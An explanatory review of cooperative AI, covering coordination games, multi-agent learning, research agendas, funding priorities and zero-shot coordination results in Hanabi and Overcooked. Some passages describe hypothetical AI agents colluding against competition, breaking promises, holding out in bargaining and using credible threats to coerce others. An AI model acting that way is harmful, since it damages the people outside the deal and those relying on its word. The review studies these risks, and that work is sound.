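# Open problems in cooperative AI: why learning agents fail to coordinate, communicate and bargain

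## Games, learning agents and kinds of failure

Cooperative AI studies how AI agents, and the people they act for, can find and keep to arrangements that leave everyone involved better off. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, when the best-known results in multi-agent learning came from chess, go and two-player poker. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The question has since become practical, because people now give tasks to AI agents that share a codebase, calendar or budget with other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested four settings of this kind and found that groups in which each user had a separate agent generally did worse than when a single agent acted for everybody.

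The field takes most of its vocabulary from machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

### Three small games

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each outcome is for each player. In the tables below, one player picks the row and the other simultaneously picks the column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

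Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to the left or to the right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both walkers get the same payoff in every cell, so this is a common-interest game, and their only difficulty is coordinating. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Both keeping right is another. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may also choose at random. The corridor game also has a random equilibrium, in which each walker tosses a coin. They bump into each other half the time and get an average payoff of 0.5, but neither can do better alone, because left and right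 are equally good against a coin-tosser.

When a game has several equilibria, the question of which one the players will end up in is called the equilibrium selection problem. Nash pointed out that in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives each player the same expected payoff, and that this need not be true in other games. A poker program can therefore compute an equilibrium strategy for the two-player game and use it against anyone, whichever equilibrium the opponent has in mind. A walker in the corridor has to consider which side the other person will choose, because keeping left works only if the other person also keeps left.

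In the next game, one equilibrium is clearly better than the other, but the players may still fail to reach it. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and both hunting hare is another. Moving from the second to the first would make both hunters better off, so it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. But hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. A hunter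 who has no idea what the partner will do, and puts *p* at one half, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. Skyrms concluded that rational players can coordinate on the stag but need some trust to do it.

Hunters need more trust in each other as the party grows. If the hunt fails unless everyone comes, and each partner independently comes with probability 0.9, the expected payoff from hunting stag is 3.6 with one partner. With three partners it is 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, which is less than the payoff from hunting hare.

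The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the customary payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other would like better. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must decide separately whether to hand a cap over. The entry also notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is best. A hunter in the stag hunt will come if convinced that the partner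 will, whereas convincing a player in the prisoner's dilemma that the other will cooperate raises the gain from defecting from 1 to 2.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Social dilemmas belong to the wider class of mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The argument for defection holds for a single round, but if the players expect to meet again, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. The folk theorem gives the conditions for this.

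### Agents that learn to play

Unlike the players in these tables, a learning agent usually cannot see the payoffs before it chooses. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. Game theorists call this a strategy, and Dafoe and colleagues use the two words more or less interchangeably.

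Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The simplest approach uses independent learners, which update only on their own observations and rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so an action that earned a good reward early in training may earn a poor one later because their policies have changed.

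Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Every learner needs partners to practise with, and copies are the easiest to obtain.

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps through tools and messages. Unlike an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the game, it typically starts with habits from its general training and no practice in that game. The two kinds of agent can still perform similarly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared them in the same environment, and both scored low in its hard setting. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5% on coordination without prior practice, and agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps scored 17.6%.

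### Four ways to fail together

"The agents failed to cooperate" can describe quite different events. Suppose four researchers each leave a language-model agent to run a queue of computing jobs overnight. The agents share one budget of tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure a model's use. In one scenario that Paliskara and colleagues built, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million, so most of the work cannot run and somebody has to decide which jobs do.

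The assistants may fail to find a joint plan even when several schedules would be acceptable to everyone. For example, each assistant starts its own jobs at midnight, and the budget runs out with the work half finished. This is the same problem as in the corridor example, and a convention as crude as alphabetical order might be enough to solve it.

A different failure occurs when the assistants do not share what they know. One researcher needs her results for a nine o'clock deadline and has told only her own assistant. The other assistants would make room for her job if they knew. Dafoe and colleagues give a similar small game in which one researcher will work on a certain problem whatever happens. A second would happily join in, but she does not know the first one's preferences, so she picks another problem and both are worse off.

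The assistants can also fail to agree on how to divide the tokens, even when they have all the relevant information. Any split is better than leaving the tokens unspent, but each assistant holds out for the split that favours its own user, and by morning nothing has run. The textbook case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to pretend not to hear the other.

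Finally, the assistants may agree on a division but be unable to rely on one another's promises. Suppose each promises to stop at 25 million tokens. Any of them could still launch more jobs once the others have held back, and an assistant that expects this has a reason to launch first. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The assistants have an agreement, but they lack a way to bind themselves to it. A player who could credibly commit to cooperate if and only if the other does would remove the problem.

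All four failures differ from a lack of individual skill. An assistant that cannot operate the job scheduler will waste the budget even if it has the whole budget to itself. Paliskara and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing requests that current models can handle one at a time. In the token-budget setting, they also ran a control with one user, one agent and no rivals. With eight or sixteen users, teams whose members could message each other did worse than both this lone agent and a single agent that served everyone. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on coordination than on basic progress in the game.

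In real records, several kinds of failure often occur together, and the same symptom can have different causes. One of the settings in *Worse Together* is a fully booked clinic where each urgent patient has a separate agent and the facts about a patient's condition arrive over several calls. Teams often missed the patient's deadline. For Claude Sonnet 5, much of the problem was that no single agent had all the facts; one did by the end in only 47% of the missed cases. For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 80%, and in 57% of the missed cases the agent handling the patient had every fact when it last acted. Better information sharing would have helped the Sonnet teams somewhat and the Opus teams much less.

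### Measuring the loss

One measure compares the players' total payoff with the highest total possible. Two hunters who settle for hare get 6 out of 8, or 75%, and two players who defect in the prisoner's dilemma get 2 out of 6, or 33%. These percentages treat a point for one player as worth the same as a point for another, and they depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but it raises the score for mutual defection to 22 out of 26, or 85%.

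A team may also fall far short of the optimum for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. In the token-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues calculated the most valuable set of jobs that would fit the budget and scored every run against it. Teams of Opus 5 agents with a message channel reached 30% of that optimum, but a single Opus 5 agent that received all the requests and acted for all the users reached only 64%. So 36 points of the teams' 70-point shortfall remained when no coordination was needed.

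This second comparison uses a coordinator baseline: the result when one agent with all the information acts for everybody. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test in which each agent holds one piece of a larger problem, turns the comparison into a formula:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (success rate of *k* agents) / (success rate of one agent with the complete input)

The lone agent faces the same task, so the ratio removes most of the effect of the task's difficulty. Teams of two already lost between 15% and 49% of the lone agent's performance. Applied to the token-budget scores, the same formula gives a loss of just over half for Opus 5 and about five eighths for Sonnet 5, whose teams reached 12% of the optimum while a coordinator reached 32%.

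The coordinator baseline measures the total loss from splitting the work but does not show which failure caused it, because a coordinator has all the facts, makes one plan, and does not need to bargain with anyone or trust anyone's word. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of embodied agents, adds an intermediate case. It compares a central policy that pools every agent's observations, separate agents that see only their own surroundings, and separate agents that can also communicate. Communication generally recovered only part of the loss.

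A well-instructed team can beat the coordinator, which is a single model with its own weaknesses. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Small gaps may be unreliable whichever baseline is used. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways of letting agents see each other's work on a retail customer-service benchmark, with 100 tasks and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model. Agents succeeded on 54% of first attempts under each design, and also with no coordination. Across two random seeds, the measured gap between equivalent configurations ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points, so a ten-point improvement in a single run could easily be noise.

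The remaining measure compares self-play with cross-play, in which agents trained in separate runs are tested together. If a hundred pairs of agents learn the corridor game from scratch, and half the pairs settle on left and half on right, every agent scores a perfect 1 with its own partner or a copy of itself. When agents from different runs are paired at random, the average is about 0.5, no better than tossing coins. With ten equally good conventions instead of two, it would be about 0.1.

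A high self-play score therefore shows only that an agent coordinates well with copies of itself, which share whatever arbitrary habits it picked up in training. It does not show zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training and with no time to adapt. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is not enough either. An agent that always chooses by coin toss averages 0.5 in both, so readers need to see both scores.

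In mixed-motive games also, an agent's score against its own copy can be a poor guide to how it will do against other agents. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3 points per round against its copy, the best joint result available, and 0 against a defector. Tests of language-model agents often have the same limitation because the team consists of several copies of one model. Even if the copies have never practised together, they had the same training and are likely to make the same guesses.

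Driverless cars were an early practical case. Dafoe and colleagues reported in 2020 that cars which did well among other autonomous vehicles had struggled with human drivers, who asserted themselves by, for example, inching forward at a junction.

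## The research agenda of cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues also used driving as one of two examples to explain what the new field would study. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The definition therefore covers both agents that cooperate and software that helps people cooperate with one another, such as machine translation.

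They wanted a technically precise problem to define the field's scope, and warned that the name would otherwise absorb neighbouring ideas such as aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. There is a fairly definite answer to whether a given set of agents in a given situation has an available outcome that would leave them all better off. The definition does not settle which of several improvements the agents should choose. It also covers only the welfare of the cooperating agents, so successful price-fixing would count as cooperation.

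### Where agents can cooperate

Dafoe and colleagues sorted opportunities for cooperation by how closely the agents' interests align, by whether the agents are people, machines or organisations, and by whose point of view the researcher takes. A researcher can take an individual's point of view and build a car that merges well, or take a planner's point of view and look for road rules that help drivers in general.

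"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, which are rare. If two players have two options each, and we consider only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the players a reason to team up, if only against the third. Yet when the paper classified publications using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", it found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. The paper called this classification a rough proxy, but the gap is large. It suggested that researchers may have favoured two-player zero-sum games because a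 computer can solve them efficiently.

By 2020 some researchers were already moving to games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Dafoe and colleagues also wanted more work on mixed motives. Partners who want exactly the same thing have no reason to deceive each other or break a promise, so agents that train only in common-interest games never have to learn whom to trust. Dafoe and colleagues also argued for starting early, because conventions are hard to change once many deployed systems depend on them.

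### Four capabilities

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" organises most of the agenda around understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, four things that help agents cooperate and that a self-driving car needs.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, or at least behaving in a way that fits it. A self-driving car should follow the local rules of the road, recognise when a driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes, and notice that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it. One open question is how agents can move from one equilibrium to a better one. Experience is enough to keep drivers on the left once everybody drives there, but agents have to find an untried arrangement by reasoning or by chance. They also need to learn one another's preferences, which people cannot fully describe and may have reasons to misstate.

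More understanding does not always produce more cooperation. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round. Cooperating in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who cannot follow this argument all the way to the first round may do better than players who can.

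Communication requires common ground, the shared background that gives a message its meaning. A self-driving car has to interpret a police officer's wave, warn the cars behind it about debris, and exchange enough information with a car of another make to drive close behind it. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues saw a wide gap between human language and the codes that agents invented during training. Language models have since narrowed that gap because they use human language. Dafoe and colleagues also asked how agents can communicate usefully when each could gain by misleading the other, and that question remains open.

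A driver who wants to cross a busy lane needs a way to commit. Drivers in that lane would make room if they were certain the car would keep moving, but not if it might stay in front of them. The simplest way to commit is to do something hard to reverse. Making a binding conditional promise, of the kind that would solve the prisoner's dilemma, is much harder. Dafoe and colleagues asked for languages in which agents could write such commitments, and for better ways to work out which commitments to make and how others will respond to them.

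Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what everyone does. For drivers, these could include a well-chosen congestion charge, or a navigation app that coordinates routes so that some drivers gain, none lose, and all have a reason to use it. Much of voting theory starts from a list of properties that a fair voting rule should have, and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" asked whether these are the right properties for groups that include both people and machines. It also called for algorithms that could predict which norms would work well, and cited a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, and so changing the game, is a harder and more important problem than cooperating within an existing game.

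### Why alignment is not enough

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its user or developer intends. Dafoe and colleagues described this as a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, in which several people or organisations have preferences that all count, and it takes those preferences as given. If alignment succeeds completely, a person and their assistant have a pure common interest, but two such pairs may still fail to cooperate. The four overnight assistants with a shared token budget could each be perfectly aligned with its own researcher and still waste the budget.

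*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) went further and showed that agents can produce a terrible result even if each is almost perfectly aligned with everybody. In its example, two agents each supply one part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each agent cares about this too, but it also receives a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same.

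If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent then does best by dropping to 5, and the same reasoning continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. Dropping one step below the other agent loses one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so a smaller bonus has the same effect if the steps are finer. A small difference between the agents' goals and ours therefore does not guarantee a small loss.

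The example assumes that the agents play once and that each maximises its own payoff. Conitzer and Oesterheld spent most of their paper on ways to escape such games.

### Agendas with a different centre

Eleven months before the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, Clifton (2020) published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda mostly about disasters. Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was concerned with AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Powerful actors using such systems could lose far more from failed bargaining than people do today, through war, extortion or long-lasting social dilemmas.

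Clifton began with Fearon's account of why rational states go to war even though war is costly for both sides. The states may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information that they have reasons to misrepresent, or they may be fighting over something that they cannot divide. Clifton set aside the last explanation with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d*, one of them would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. On average, they get

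fighting: *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*

drawing lots with the same odds: *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*

If *d* is 100, *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 20, the countries can expect 40 and 20 from fighting, or 60 and 40 from drawing lots. So they can share an indivisible territory fairly without a war. But they need to agree on the odds, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. They also need to respect the result, even though the loser of the draw gets nothing by accepting it and could expect 40 or 20 from fighting, depending on which country it is. This is why Clifton's agenda gives so much space to credibility and to bargaining with incomplete information.

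AI could change both, because AI agents may be able to inspect one another's workings or modify themselves to make a promise binding. Clifton left open whether this would help, since greater transparency could encourage dangerous commitments as well as useful ones. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but has less reason to do so if the other driver can't see it.

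Conitzer and Oesterheld focused on the mathematics, arguing that game theory needs new foundations because AI agents differ from the players it usually describes. An agent may meet a copy of itself, read its opponent's code, or be unsure whether it is in the real world or a simulation. They illustrated the last case with the trust game, in which one player can give $10 to another, who receives triple that amount and may return any part of it. A selfish receiver would keep all $30, so a giver who expects this gives nothing.

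Now suppose the giver can first simulate the receiver. A receiver holding $30 may be the simulation, in which case keeping the money would mean that the real receiver never gets any. This is a reason to return some of it. How strong the reason is depends on how likely the receiver thinks it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree on how to calculate such probabilities.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also called equilibrium selection an important and understudied problem that affects all their other topics. If a new method creates several cooperative equilibria, each agent may play its part in the one it prefers, and the combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

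Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld were all among the authors of a broader report two years later. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, started from what can go wrong rather than from what agents need to be able to do. They divided failures into three kinds according to the agents' goals and what we want the agents to do:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal but fail to act together.
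- Conflict: the agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where we want them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

"Conflict" has an unusually wide meaning here, covering wars and lawsuits but also overfishing, which can happen without hostility. Holding out for a better split and breaking a promise, two of the overnight assistants' failures, would both count as conflict.

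Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained one to follow American driving rules, pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to follow Indian rules, pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers trained the models to clash, the result shows that two sensible policies can fail when combined, but not how often this would happen in practice.

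Hammond and colleagues expect better general abilities to reduce miscoordination, but warn that the same improvement could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome we want. If they are right, we can expect capable agents to learn to cooperate without special research only in common-interest games, if at all.

The report also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to failures whatever the agents' goals are. One is information asymmetry. A fact that only one agent knows can cause miscoordination in a team or conflict between rivals. The others are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (new goals or abilities that appear only in the group) and multi-agent security. Several of these come from complex systems research and computer security, and do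 not fit neatly under the four capabilities of 2020. For example, an error that is harmless in one agent may grow as it passes through a network. Because of its focus on risk, the report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of multi-agent systems, as it acknowledges.

### Funding and priorities in 2026

The paper by Dafoe and colleagues led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million charity. The foundation's early grants followed the agendas closely. By December 2024 it listed twelve grants worth a little over $3 million. They included $500,000 for Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, $450,000 for work on negotiation by language models, and $134,175 for a contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

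The current priorities are closer to those of the 2025 report. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million for technical research. ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Applicants could request up to $1 million per project, twice the largest grant on the 2024 list. Applications closed in August, and the foundation expected to announce the recipients in the autumn.

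The call was for work on large populations of agents that belong to different people and organisations. The foundation argued that in most present-day cases a single actor runs the whole team, but that this is starting to change. It expected companies to solve some of the resulting problems for commercial reasons and wanted to pay for the research that they would neglect. It named four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
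- the science of agent networks, including how they fail and how collective abilities emerge
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- methods for monitoring deployed populations of agents and limiting the harm they do

The call includes commitment, which was on the 2020 list, but does not name bargaining or communication as separate areas. Much of the call is about observing and controlling groups of agents rather than making each agent better at cooperating. In August and September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation also published lessons from recent multi-agent safety incidents and a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI.

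Individual researchers still consider the older problems important. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes talks by two of them. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, recommended work on multi-agent evaluations, on detecting and preventing collusion, and on "agentic inequality", the advantage that people with better agents may have over others. Oesterheld returned to equilibrium selection. He proposed looking for interventions that improve the outcome whichever equilibrium the agents choose, and improving language models' reasoning about questions such as what makes a bargain fair.

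### Could better cooperators do more harm?

Dafoe and colleagues themselves raised the objection that people who cooperate well can use the skill against others. Criminals benefit from reputation systems on hidden websites, and firms that coordinate their prices gain at their customers' expense. The abilities that help an agent cooperate can also help it coerce. An agent that understands others knows their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. Removing coercion altogether would be difficult because many cooperative arrangements depend on punishment. A contract, for example, works partly because a court will penalise whoever breaks it.

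The authors replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be good overall. Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that occurs only sometimes. They also expected improvements in cooperation to add up, but improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about equally matched. Finally, they argued that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have historically tended to outcompete smaller and more parasitic ones.

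The historical argument is the weakest. Many states grew by conquest, and their success does not show that the people they absorbed were better off. The chess comparison works best for threats that merely transfer wealth, as the authors accepted. For destructive threats they relied on deterrence, and observed that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction. But Clifton warns that the losses from a single failure may grow enormously as the actors become more powerful. The hypothesis also assumes that many people share in the improvement. If a few companies or governments have much better agents than everyone else, threats may not cancel out and benefits may not spread, so Hammond's concern about agentic inequality applies directly to this reply.

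A more practical answer is to first develop the abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggested contracts that every party must sign, because the victim of a threat would refuse to sign one. They also suggested channels for cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. These ideas give some protection against coercion but little against exclusion, since the members of a cartel would all willingly sign. The Cooperative AI Foundation now treats the problem as one for each project to consider. Hammond advised researchers at the summer school to consider, before choosing a project, whether their work could be misused or could backfire.

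### Is it a new field?

Cooperative AI is partly a new name for work that economists, biologists and computer scientists were already doing. Dafoe and colleagues credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with calling for research on mixed motives in 1997, and several of the dimensions in their agenda resemble hers.

They replied that a research field is a bet on which people should talk to one another. They thought that researchers working on negotiation, language, voting and reinforcement learning lacked a common goal and vocabulary, and rarely talked to the social scientists who study cooperation. Their citation counts, which show a gap between economics and reinforcement learning, support part of this.

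The bet has had mixed results so far. The field has its own funder, and researchers who proposed competing agendas have written a report together. But in 2023 Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote that their agenda as a whole had received little study, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues described the risks of multi-agent systems as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". The field also lacks a fully shared vocabulary. Hammond and colleagues had to explain that they use "conflict" more broadly than most authors, and Conitzer and Oesterheld had to warn readers that the foundations of cooperative AI lie mainly in what economists call noncooperative game theory.

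## Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Nobody gains by cheating in a common-interest game, but the players can still fail to coordinate, as the two walkers in the corridor do when they pick different sides. Each should keep left if the other will, but the same is true of keeping right, so they can't settle on a side by reasoning from the payoffs alone and need something else to break the tie.

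### Conventions and focal points

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that precedent can break a tie between equally good options. When people face the same coordination problem repeatedly, they may settle into a regular pattern, which Lewis called a convention. On the road, for example, almost everyone keeps left, everyone expects the others to, and each person prefers to as long as the others do. This convention is arbitrary, since keeping right would have worked equally well, but once it exists nobody has a reason to depart from it. A newcomer can't work out the convention from the payoffs and has to learn it from the people who already follow it.

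The economist Thomas Schelling had studied how people coordinate without a precedent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 out of 42 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they guessed blindly. Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out to both players and each can expect the other to notice it.

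Focal points depend on shared background. The people who answered Schelling's New York question lived in New Haven, and their trains to the city arrived at Grand Central. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered agents without shared background that have only a description of the game.

### The lever game

In one example game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

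Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0 and earn the full payoff every time. Agents from another training run have probably settled on a different one. Nothing distinguishes these nine levers from one another, so separately trained agents match about one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They could earn 0.9 every time by both pulling the 0.9 lever, which is the only lever that each can single out from the description of the game. It would still be the right choice if it paid only 0.2. But self-play leads agents away from it, because a pair that trains together can always do better with one of the other levers.

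Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Other-Play. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' parts of a joint plan, and let J be the average payoff when they play together. The two methods look for the plan that maximises different quantities:

self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

A symmetry is a way of relabelling situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine 1.0 levers, while the 0.9 lever stays where it is. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*, and otherwise pulls a favourite among the nine. After a random shuffle, the two favourites coincide one time in nine, so the Other-Play score is

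0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

This is about 0.11 when *q* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *q* is 1. In every training episode, each agent sees its own randomly shuffled version of the game, so it can't rely on arbitrary labels.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the designer of the partner can't do better than to use it too, and that no other method both could adopt would give them a higher payoff. The proof assumes that the options have no labels with a shared meaning. The algorithm also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for levers or playing cards but much harder for road traffic. Ignoring labels can also be a mistake when a convention already exists. For example, a car that treated left and right as interchangeable would ignore which side of the road other drivers use.

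### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players try to build five coloured stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to tell another player which of her cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, so a good team gives them extra meanings. For example, a hint about a colour may also mean that the player should play or discard a particular card.

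Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each training method, using four neural-network designs and three random seeds per design. Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

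| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play shuffled the card colours during training. In the card-prediction task, agents also learned to judge whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged them to rely on facts about the cards. Together, the two changes closed most of the gap while barely reducing self-play performance.

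An agent that scores well in cross-play with closely related agents can still do poorly with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, and the pair lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and the pair lost all its lives in 45% of games.

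By 2025, agents could do well in cross-play without a list of symmetries. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) described the game to their agent in words instead of a long string of bits, and trained it by ordinary self-play. In two-player games, it scored about as high with separately trained copies as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the text, because two situations that differ only in the colours of the cards have almost the same description, so the agent tends to treat them alike. The same agent can play in games of two to five players, whereas earlier agents could play only with the number they were trained for. It also cooperated better than the other agents with partners trained by different methods. Scores still fell when more separately trained players joined a game.

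General-purpose language models have improved quickly at Hanabi but remain behind experienced human players. When Sudhakar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to play, it scored no more than 3 or 4 points. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 later models, and the best averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced humans. The test included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but no models released in 2026, so it probably understates what current models can do.

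One clear advantage of the language models was that mixing them did not cause a collapse like the one from 24 points to 2.5. When Ramesh and colleagues put two different models in a team, the score was between those that the weaker and stronger models achieved alone. This is probably because the models learned from similar human writing and have no private code to unlearn. If so, they are better equipped than earlier agents to work with an unfamiliar partner, although they play the game less well.

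### What went wrong in Overcooked

The other standard test is Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks in a small kitchen put ingredients in pots, serve the soup on plates and deliver it. They share the reward for each delivery. Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks can see everything. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and also trained a simple model to imitate human players. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

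For several years, researchers took such results as evidence of clashing conventions, for example when one cook circles the kitchen clockwise and the other goes anticlockwise. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) showed that much of the problem had a simpler cause, which was that the agents had trained on too narrow a range of positions. They trained ten agents in each of the five original kitchens and paired them in every combination. They then trained new agents from a wider range of starting positions, collected from games between mismatched pairs. The new agents still practised only with themselves.

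| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

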